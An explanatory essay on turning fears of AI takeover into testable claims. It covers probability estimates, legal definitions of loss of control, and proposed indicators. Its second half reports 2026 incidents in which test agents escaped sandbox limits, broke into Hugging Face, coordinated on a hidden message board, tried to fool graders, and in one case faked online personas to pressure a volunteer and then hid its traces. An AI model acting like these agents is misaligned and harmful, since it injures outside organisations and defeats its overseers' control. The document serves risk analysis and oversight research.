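| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

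Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. The fourth premise specifies the damage in dollars, equal to the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas. The fifth premise, the takeover itself, is less exact because he gives no way to measure humanity's power or to establish that its loss is permanent. The sixth is a judgement about how much the future would be worth, which no measurement could settle. Without it, his estimate of the chance of a takeover is 5.4%.

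Carlsmith admits that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market and encourages others to sharpen them. Researchers can still look for evidence on each premise separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does this with a closely related list of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

His 5% estimate excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, such as a general's coup with loyal drones. It also excludes gradual disempowerment, unless AI systems seek power along the way.

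Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also mislead, and Carlsmith discusses three ways this might happen. First, it's hard to imagine vividly that the earlier premises are true. To estimate the fifth premise, we have to assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite whatever laws, tests and earlier accidents came first. Someone who pictures today's governments calmly switching off a rogue system will probably give the fifth premise too low a probability, because in this scenario governments have just failed to stop one.

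The answer also depends on how many premises the author divides the argument into. People are reluctant to give any premise 99%, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Ten premises at 90% each come to only 35%. (Carlsmith refers readers to Yudkowsky, who calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".) The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. That makes 5% a lower limit, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

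These are good reasons to be careful with the product, but they don't show that a single guess would be better. Someone who guesses 5% or 50% may be relying on the same steps without having examined them. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He doubts this removes much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

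Small changes to the probabilities of the premises make a big difference to the final estimate. If we add ten percentage points to each of the first five, the product rises from 5% to 12%, so Carlsmith could have reached his later estimate without changing his mind much about any one premise. When he tried low and high probabilities, his results ranged from about 1% to 40%.

### Counting deaths

Forecasters need a question whose answer can later be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the institute's tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks between June and October 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of all humans dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population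 in six years, would fall well below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures are dated, because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, but they still show where the two groups disagreed. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did. But dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though dividing medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe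 would lead to extinction.

The superforecasters and the experts didn't converge, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, and we can't tell from their later record which group to believe. By mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The two groups had done about equally well overall.

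The tournament's definitions specify the threshold and the time window, but they are based on deaths rather than power. A machine government that killed 9% of humanity and ruled the rest forever would not count as a catastrophe. The definitions could, however, include a terrorist using AI to design a disease that killed 11%, even though nobody had taken power.

Another survey applied the 10% figure to much milder harm. *Appendix B*, the questionnaire from an older poll of Americans, defines a "global risk" as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population, which would include a bad recession. Of the 573 people who estimated the chance that AI would cause such harm within ten years, about 28% put it below 20% and another 28% put it above 60%. They may have disagreed about AI or been thinking of different events, because the question covered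 "intended or unintended" harm and did not specify who or what would be responsible.

### What official definitions cover

Governments and their advisers usually write about *loss of control* rather than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines this as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether an extremely costly recovery would count. The new definition includes such cases, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases an emergency plan on the distinction between them and cases where recovery is impossible.

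The word "anyone's" in the definition excludes an AI-assisted seizure of power, because a dictator whose AI army obeys him has the army under his control. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because every AI system in the economy might do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole changed in ways that no owner had chosen.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by AI scientists from several countries, comes closer to the gradual version. Its definition of loss of control covers both "passively ceding control" and AI systems undermining it. But people cede some control whenever they let software sort their email, and the definition has no threshold for when this becomes dangerous.

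The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal duties for general-purpose AI. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is a much lower bar than the international report's, because the loss needn't be permanent and reliable control is an easy standard to miss. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. That would arguably be a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the international report's. An official could therefore count past losses of control under one definition and none under the other.

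According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the European code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Concentration of power appears only among the examples they should consider when they look for further risks.

California's law SB 53 has the most exact numbers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and by one of three routes:

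- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

A sudden takeover would almost certainly qualify under the law, but so would an accident that injured 51 people and ended the same day. Gradual disempowerment would not qualify, because it has no single incident. On a plain reading, a coup in which a general closely supervises his drones would not qualify either, even if they shoot thousands of people, because the drones are supervised and are not evading anyone. The law also exempts "lawful activity of the federal government", which could include a president gradually replacing officials with AI.

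SB 53 has a lower threshold for reporting. If a developer loses control of one of these models and even one person is hurt, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. This is sensible, because a state that waited until there were more than 50 victims would learn about the problem late.

These definitions are meant to determine who has to do what, not to predict anything, so the lack of a date isn't a fault. But anyone who wants to use one in a forecast should check which kind of takeover it covers.

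| Wording | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | AI-assisted seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's premises | Yes | Only if AI systems seek power | No |
| Tournament's "catastrophe" | Only if over 10% of people die within five years | Only if over 10% of people die within five years | Only if over 10% of people die within five years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Unclear | No |
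| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Yes | Yes, if people passively cede control | No |
| Loss of control in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Yes | Only if people can't reliably direct or stop a model | No |
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | Yes, above its threshold for harm | No | Mostly not |

None of them covers Theusch's fear that a self-driving truck will take his job.

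### Two versions of "robots will take over"

Here is one way to turn the phrase into two testable claims. The numbers are illustrative, and someone with a different fear could change them.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | AI systems that no person or organisation directs | Firms, public bodies and consumers, who each choose AI over people |
| What they take | Control of armed forces, electricity grids or telecommunications | Nothing by force; people lose their economic weight and their say in official decisions |
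| Route | Hacking, deception or human helpers | Ordinary purchases and management decisions, because AI is cheaper or faster |
| Threshold | Countries with over half of the world's people lose control of at least one of these | In at least ten OECD countries, labour's share of national income stays below 30% for five years, and officials correct fewer than half of the wrong AI decisions in a yearly audit |
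| Time window | Within a single year, before the end of 2035 | Before the end of 2050 |
| Reversibility | Governments try for 90 days to regain control, and fail | Each country's government tries for three years to raise both numbers, and neither rises by five points |
| Who decides | A panel of engineers and lawyers from five countries, chosen in advance | Statistics offices and independent auditors, under rules published in advance |
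| Leading indicators | How long models can evade shutdown in tests, how often they try, and what they may do without human approval | Labour's share in the industries that use most AI, the audit results, and the share of taxes that comes from people's wages and spending |
| What would count against it | By the end of 2030, models that could hide for a month make no attempt to escape in 3,000 varied trials | By 2040, AI does half of the work that people did in 2025, but officials still correct as many errors and parliaments follow public opinion as often |

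Nora could apply her 10% to the sudden version, but she should probably lower the number a little. That version is narrower than "AI will take over by the end of 2035", so some events she had in mind no longer count.

The panel would need rules for awkward cases. A blackout caused by faulty software doesn't count, because nobody has taken control of the grid. If a criminal gang directs the AI systems, the event is misuse. If the panel still can't tell after a year who was in charge, it records the question as unresolved. One limit of this test is that the panel may be unable to meet if AI does take over half of the world.

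To avoid waiting for that, Nora could add a smaller claim with the same rules, in which AI systems control the electricity supply of a million people for 90 days. Many engineers and lawyers would still be able to judge whether it had happened. A small takeover wouldn't prove that a big one was coming, but if AI systems had the means to carry out a small one for years and never did, Nora should find a big one less likely.

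### Signs to watch before a sudden takeover

A *leading indicator* is something measurable now that should change before the feared event if the account of that event is right. Such an indicator would be useless if AI systems went from harmless to all-powerful overnight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says that a loss of control would probably not happen that fast, and uses Hemingway's description of bankruptcy, "gradually, and then suddenly". The interview introduces a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), *AI Loss of Control Risk*, whose subtitle, "Indications & Warning", is intelligence analysts' term for signs of a coming attack.

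*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but concluded that institutions should keep monitoring the components that would make such a scenario possible. Three of these components are worth measuring separately, because a takeover would need all three.

The first thing to measure is a model's ability to avoid being shut down. Testers could let it run on a closed network of computers while a skilled team tried to find it and shut it down, and record how long it lasted. The second is how often models try to escape when nobody has asked them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as a separate question from what they can do. A model that could last a month may be safer than that result suggests if it never tries to escape, and one that keeps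 trying is only a nuisance if it lasts ten minutes.

The remaining component is permission. Stix and colleagues suggest that policymakers focus on where people use AI systems and which tools and permissions they give them, because nobody yet understands models' abilities and tendencies well enough. A regulator could count the power stations and military units in which an AI system can act without a human's approval. One advantage of this count is that people can lower it directly. But it can also rise because AI has become more trustworthy, so on its own it measures how bad a takeover could be rather than how likely one is.

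The early test in the table combines ability with attempts. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of attempts is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, that's one in a thousand. Suppose Nora commits herself in advance to lowering her 10% to 3% after a clean record, and thinks a clean record has a 60% chance. Her average afterwards has to stay at 10%, so she must also commit herself to about 20% if the record isn't clean:

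(0.10 − 0.60 × 0.03) / 0.40 ≈ 0.205

The right figure after a clean record depends on how well the testers disguise the trials, so it may not be 3%. They should include trials that look like ordinary work, and Nora should decide before she sees the results how much those trials count.

### Measuring the gradual version

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because firms and states need them, so a measure of gradual disempowerment should cover both the need and the influence. Labour's share of income is the obvious place to start. It measures how much of an economy's income goes to people for their work, and statistics offices already publish it. The 30% threshold is half the level where the share has stayed in the United States, and is otherwise arbitrary.

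But labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2015 Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. If wages stay the same while GDP grows by a quarter, a labour share of 50% drops to 40%, even though workers have lost no influence. High oil prices have a similar effect in Norway. Weaker trade unions can also lower the share, and so can companies that charge more because they face little competition. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is profit.

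If AI is the cause, labour's share should fall earliest and furthest in the industries that use AI most. A fall of the same size in trucking, hairdressing and software would suggest another cause. Measuring labour's share against the national income that residents receive, rather than GDP, would remove much of the Irish problem.

The share can also stay high when it ought to fall. A few thousand AI engineers with enormous salaries could keep it high while most people had no paid work, so it would help to publish the median worker's earnings alongside it. In the simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time before they collapse, so any indicator based on wages might give a late warning.

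The second measure is about decisions that no human can reverse. Auditors could submit 1,000 invented applications for benefits, permits or tax refunds in which the correct answer is clear, appeal the ones the AI system decides wrongly, and count how many of those errors a human official corrects within 60 days. They would need to count corrections because an official can have the legal right to overrule a program without using it, like the manager who approves the top name on the list every time. With 1,000 wrong decisions to appeal, the result would be accurate to about three percentage points.

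Other things would also affect this number. An office that loses half its staff will correct fewer mistakes, and so will one whose rules leave no room for discretion. Officials were also slow to admit errors before they had computers. The auditors should therefore run the same test in offices that don't use AI, and attribute to AI only the difference between the two groups of offices.

Neither measure is enough alone. Norway could drop below 30% in a year of very high oil prices and remain a healthy democracy. A badly run country could fail the audit while its economy still depended entirely on human workers. The share of taxes that comes from people's wages and spending is a useful third indicator, because it shows how much a government still needs its citizens' work. But it can also fall because parliament cuts income tax, so it should be a sign to watch rather than part of the threshold.

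The gradual claim can fail in two different ways. If AI never replaces many people, disempowerment won't have happened by 2050, but we still won't know whether Kulveit and colleagues were right about what happens when firms and states stop needing people. If AI replaces half of human work by 2040 and people keep their influence, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues propose. Political scientists can check part of this by comparing opinion polls with the laws parliaments later pass, particularly where voters and AI companies want different things. The comparison can mislead, though, because companies that shape public opinion will make parliament appear to be obeying the voters.

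### What precision can cost

The gradual claim is true only if governments try to win back human influence and fail. But people might be so comfortable, or so persuaded by AI-written news, that they never elect a government that tries. The claim would then be false in 2050, even if Kulveit and colleagues would regard their worst fears as having come true. Carlsmith warns that overly precise premises can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios" in this way. We could drop the requirement, but then the claim would also count a country whose citizens had willingly handed over decisions and could take them back next year.

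Requiring numbers also favours whatever is easiest to count. Four of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found end in human extinction, and they suspect this is partly because extinction is simple to calculate. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. They also used a single estimate of an event's cost in dollars to measure both its severity and its persistence. A world in which people were rich and safe but permanently without influence would cost almost nothing by that measure, so it would count as neither severe nor persistent.

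People can also meet a threshold on paper without changing what it was meant to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI company xAI bases its thresholds for extra safeguards on scores on public benchmarks, which any developer can study in advance. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company could stop training just short of that. A government could hide a low labour share by paying citizens to do pointless jobs and recording the payments as wages.

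AI systems might do the same. The European code's glossary includes, as a form of deception, a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforming. If Nora's main indicator is how long a model can evade shutdown in a test, a model could appear harmless by letting the team catch it. Secret trials, several indicators and auditors the company doesn't pay would make cheating harder, though none would rule it out.

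Exact numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Stix and colleagues place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100, with this formula:

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The figure of $550 trillion (5.5 × 10¹⁴) stands for human extinction, which scores 100 on their scale. Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage scores 81, although it is less than a five-hundredth of that amount, because the scale is logarithmic. Such a scale is reasonable for amounts that differ so much, and they call their units arbitrary. But a reader who sees 81 next to 100 could easily think the two disasters are nearly equally bad.

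The superforecasters' 2.13% also looks exact, but nobody can tell a 2.13% risk from a 2.5% one. According to the international report, AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk, unlike those used in aviation and nuclear power. Inventing a limit wouldn't supply the missing data.

Rough numbers are still worth publishing if readers can see where they came from. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his very lightly, and reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. But he gave a figure for each premise, so a critic who changes only the fifth figure, to 10%, can see that her total is a quarter of his. His later estimate of more than 10% is less useful for this kind of comparison because the note announcing it gives no new figures for the premises.

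## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 count as evidence of takeover?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders while being tested on their hacking skills. The testers had not intended these attacks.

The biggest attack began during ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises OpenAI uses to test its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced its usual safeguards for the test but meant to stop the agents from accessing the internet or communicating with each other. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July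 they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, so meeting other agents seems to have mattered a great deal.

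Anthropic then checked its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people online to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

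Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500, and AISI's is one in 12. AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet and a very hard task, and the two organizations tested different mixes of models, so we can't tell from either figure how often AI agents in general do such things.

OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice. A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using one during an ExploitGym test, but OpenAI admits in its technical report that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company rebuilt the affected system in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board a day later. OpenAI recognised its own part in the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks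 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunt about this record, and the company's own report supports it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company didn't find out until late July. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. AISI did better. It discovered the problem three days after the behaviour began and stopped its tests within about an hour.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and "swarm"

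AISI calls the behaviour "unsanctioned", which means only that nobody had permitted it. Scientific American covered the same report under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*, which suggests that the agents had turned against their owners. AISI's explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them.

Bruce Schneier also uses "rogue" in the headline of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), but in the text he prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. That term is closer to what the investigators found. The comparison is imperfect because a genie follows the exact wording of the wish, while OpenAI's agents ignored instructions to use one particular weakness in each exercise.

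"Escaped" is accurate for OpenAI's agents, which got past barriers that were supposed to hold them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) uses the word, and so does Anthropic in its statement about its competitor, so the strong language doesn't come only from the press. The word can mislead if it suggests that the agents wanted freedom. A pupil who climbs out of a window during an exam to look for the answers in the staff room has also escaped, but only to do better in the exam.

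The word "swarm" came from the agents, who used it on the message board and in their written reasoning. The word fits because they divided up work and followed each other's orders. But OpenAI says the swarm was not perfectly coherent and that agents got in each other's way.

Other wording understates what the agents knew. In late July, before the investigators had published anything, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others said that they should carry on because the task was impossible and their peers were doing the same.

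| Word or phrase | What it claims | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsanctioned" | Behaviour: nobody permitted it | True | True | True |
| "Escaped" | Behaviour: they got past a barrier | True | False, the way was open by mistake | False, AISI had allowed internet access |
| "Swarm" | Behaviour: many acted together | True | False | Mostly false, though a few shared accounts |
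| "Rogue" | Motive: they turned against their owners | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| "Didn't know it was hacking" | Motive: they meant no harm | Contradicted by their own reasoning | Partly true | Unclear |

Anthropic's agents are a mixed case because they had reason to think everything they saw was part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that someone had staged everything.

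Other phrases describe people's intentions, but a reader could easily take them as verdicts on the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that AISI had "accidentally attacked" others. Both remarks may be fair to the testers. AISI didn't mean to attack anybody, but its agent planned its deception over many steps.

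### Did the agents want power?

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a code as proof. Many of the exercises are impossible because the specified weakness can't lead to the code. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would check *how* they got the code, so they looked for ways to fool the grader.

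Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got the code, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed.

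This is good evidence against the idea that the agents wanted to rule anything, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, in which a machine seeks power only because power is useful. Of the same 100 attackers, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting passwords or shared computing resources. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and pursued whatever access might be useful to the group. So these agents sought modest power as a means to an end. Neither investigation found an agent that sought power for its own sake, or for use after the test.

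The agents' attitude to their own survival is more surprising. Several ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or fail their own task, because the others would learn something from the result. That supports LeCun's view that AI systems needn't have a drive for self-preservation. But it also fits Russell's reply about the robot that fetches coffee, because if another robot can fetch it, the first one is expendable. (For these agents, of course, the end of a run was not the end of the model.)

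### The incidents against the slots

The table compares the incidents with the slots of a testable takeover claim:

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | AI-assisted seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Fits: hundreds of agents that no person directed | Doesn't fit: no firm or consumer was choosing AI over people | Doesn't fit: no plotter gave the orders |
| What the actor takes | Servers, passwords and data, but no army, power grid or telephone network | Nobody lost income or a say in government | No part of any state |
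| Route | Fits: hacking, and attempted deception in AISI's test | Doesn't fit: the agents broke in, and no manager had handed them the work | Doesn't fit: the agents ignored their owners' limits |
| Threshold | Far below it | Not approached | Not approached |
| Time window | Days, which fits a sudden event | Too short to show anything | Fast enough for a coup, but nobody attempted one |
| Reversibility | The owners regained control within days or weeks | Nothing to reverse | Nothing to reverse |

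The incidents match the sudden version of an AI takeover in actor and route, but the agents took far less than that version describes. The incidents also don't come close to meeting Nora's smaller claim, in which AI systems hold the electricity supply of a million people for 90 days.

The agents did not gain lasting control. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI began removing them from its own systems on 20 July, deleting 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI had stopped all use of the model that led the attack by 25 July, and it shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. This was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, but it arguably was one by the European code's much lower standard.

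There is less evidence about whether the agents would resist being stopped. Nobody observed them resisting, or properly tested whether they would. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some posted about it on the message board, and one thought about getting a new password but decided to wait. OpenAI's account of the shutdown doesn't mention any agent trying to prevent it. But most of the leading agents had already stopped on 12 July, apparently because an outside process ended their runs without warning, so they had no chance to resist. The investigators' brief ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI began its own clean-up.

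The agents did get around obstacles, which is a milder form of resistance. They rebuilt their message board within a day after testing resumed. They often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks but rarely seemed to think about hiding from people. AISI's worst case is more troubling. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

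Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, apart from exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

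### Why the other two kinds of takeover are hardly affected

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every AI agent obeyed perfectly. The agents in these incidents caused trouble by doing what nobody wanted, so more break-ins like these wouldn't add to the evidence for gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure to hand over judgement to AI because the alternative is too slow. The investigation illustrates this better than the attack does. Wijk and colleagues knew that human researchers would have made fewer mistakes, but people couldn't have read so much in the time available. They write that they had to defer to the AI agents "to a substantial extent". This is only one case, though, and the people involved could still check samples, find errors and publish their doubts.

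An AI-assisted seizure of power needs a plotter, and nobody ordered this attack. The agents also ignored their instructions, which might make a general less willing to rely on them in a coup. But the incidents are some evidence that a plotter could have the means. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to its research model, and hundreds of copies of it could break into a well-known technology company in a few days. That makes the third route described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in which a few insiders have sole access to exceptional hacking systems, somewhat easier to imagine. OpenAI also found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them, which a plotter might be able to exploit. Tests of hacking skills can't show whether anyone would try to seize power, or whether soldiers and officials would let him succeed.

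### A warning, or a security failure?

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot". On this reading, parts of the sudden takeover story that were once speculation have now happened. Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would coordinate, and in this incident hundreds of copies of one model did, although their developer had tried to keep them apart. The copies knew they were exceeding their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. Of the roughly 1,300 agents whose transcripts the investigators had, three to six considered alerting a human, but none did.

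This only partly supports Karnofsky. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it suspects that the unauthorised cooperation came from that training. Both models also belonged to the same company, so the attack doesn't show that rival companies' systems would side with each other, which Karnofsky's scenario requires. Unlike Bostrom's machine, which would wait until it was sure of winning, the agents were so active that they caused an outage in early July that set off a security investigation.

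The other reading is that the incidents were security failures under conditions that hardly exist outside a laboratory. The testers had switched off safeguards and told the agents to hack something. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Anthropic sees its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own".

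Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and some of the evidence fits it badly. Unusual conditions explain why the agents had so much opportunity to misbehave, but they don't fully explain why the agents took it. In all four of its runs, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, in two of them after persuading itself that the company must be part of the exercise. AISI found that its agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software, found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, and used it to copy the original.

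Both readings can be partly right, since weak security and a model's efforts to get past it can contribute to the same incident. They differ on how surprising the incidents would be if no takeover were coming. Suppose Nora had thought that an incident like OpenAI's was 80% likely by now if a sudden takeover is coming by the end of 2035, and 50% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80/50 = 1.6, and her 10% rises to about 15%. Someone who favours the second reading might say that careless testing would probably have produced such an incident anyway, and put the second figure at 75%. The ratio is then 1.07, and 10% becomes 10.6%. On either estimate, the incidents are some evidence of a coming takeover, but not proof.

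Nora's early test is whether models that could hide for a month make any attempt to escape in 3,000 trials. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents could hide for that long, so the incidents don't decide the test. They do expose a gap in the test's rules, which don't specify whether breaking out to cheat on an exam counts as an attempt to escape. Nora should settle whether it does before the next incident.

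### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations for the next two or three years:

| What to watch | If the incidents were a warning | If they were a security failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with solvable tasks and clear limits | Some agents still attack outsiders | Such attacks almost disappear |
| Ordinary use, with safeguards on | Similar incidents begin to appear | Incidents stay rare and minor |
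| Tighter isolation and live monitoring | Each more capable model finds a new way round them | They hold for one model after another |
| What agents do with the access they gain | Some keep it after the task ends, or hide it from people | They use it for the task and then stop |
| Attempts to shut agents down | Some agents delay or evade them | Agents don't interfere |

Anthropic offers a little early evidence for the right-hand column, since only the newest of its three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because the model behind most of the bad behaviour there, Mythos 5, was newer than Opus 4.7.

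A fall in the number of known incidents would not be enough to confirm the second reading, because it could also happen if models had learned to hide their actions. Testers would again need disguised trials, and should let outsiders examine the results. AISI and Anthropic have both said they plan to have METR review their incidents.

Investigators could also tell the readings apart without waiting for another break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to examine whether agents would have gone further under different circumstances, and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. OpenAI has since found that unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that contributed to its research model. If the company retrains a similar model without rewarding such behaviour,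 and the model then leaves outsiders alone even when its task is impossible, the second reading will look much stronger. If the model finds another forbidden route, it will be harder to attribute the behaviour to the test.
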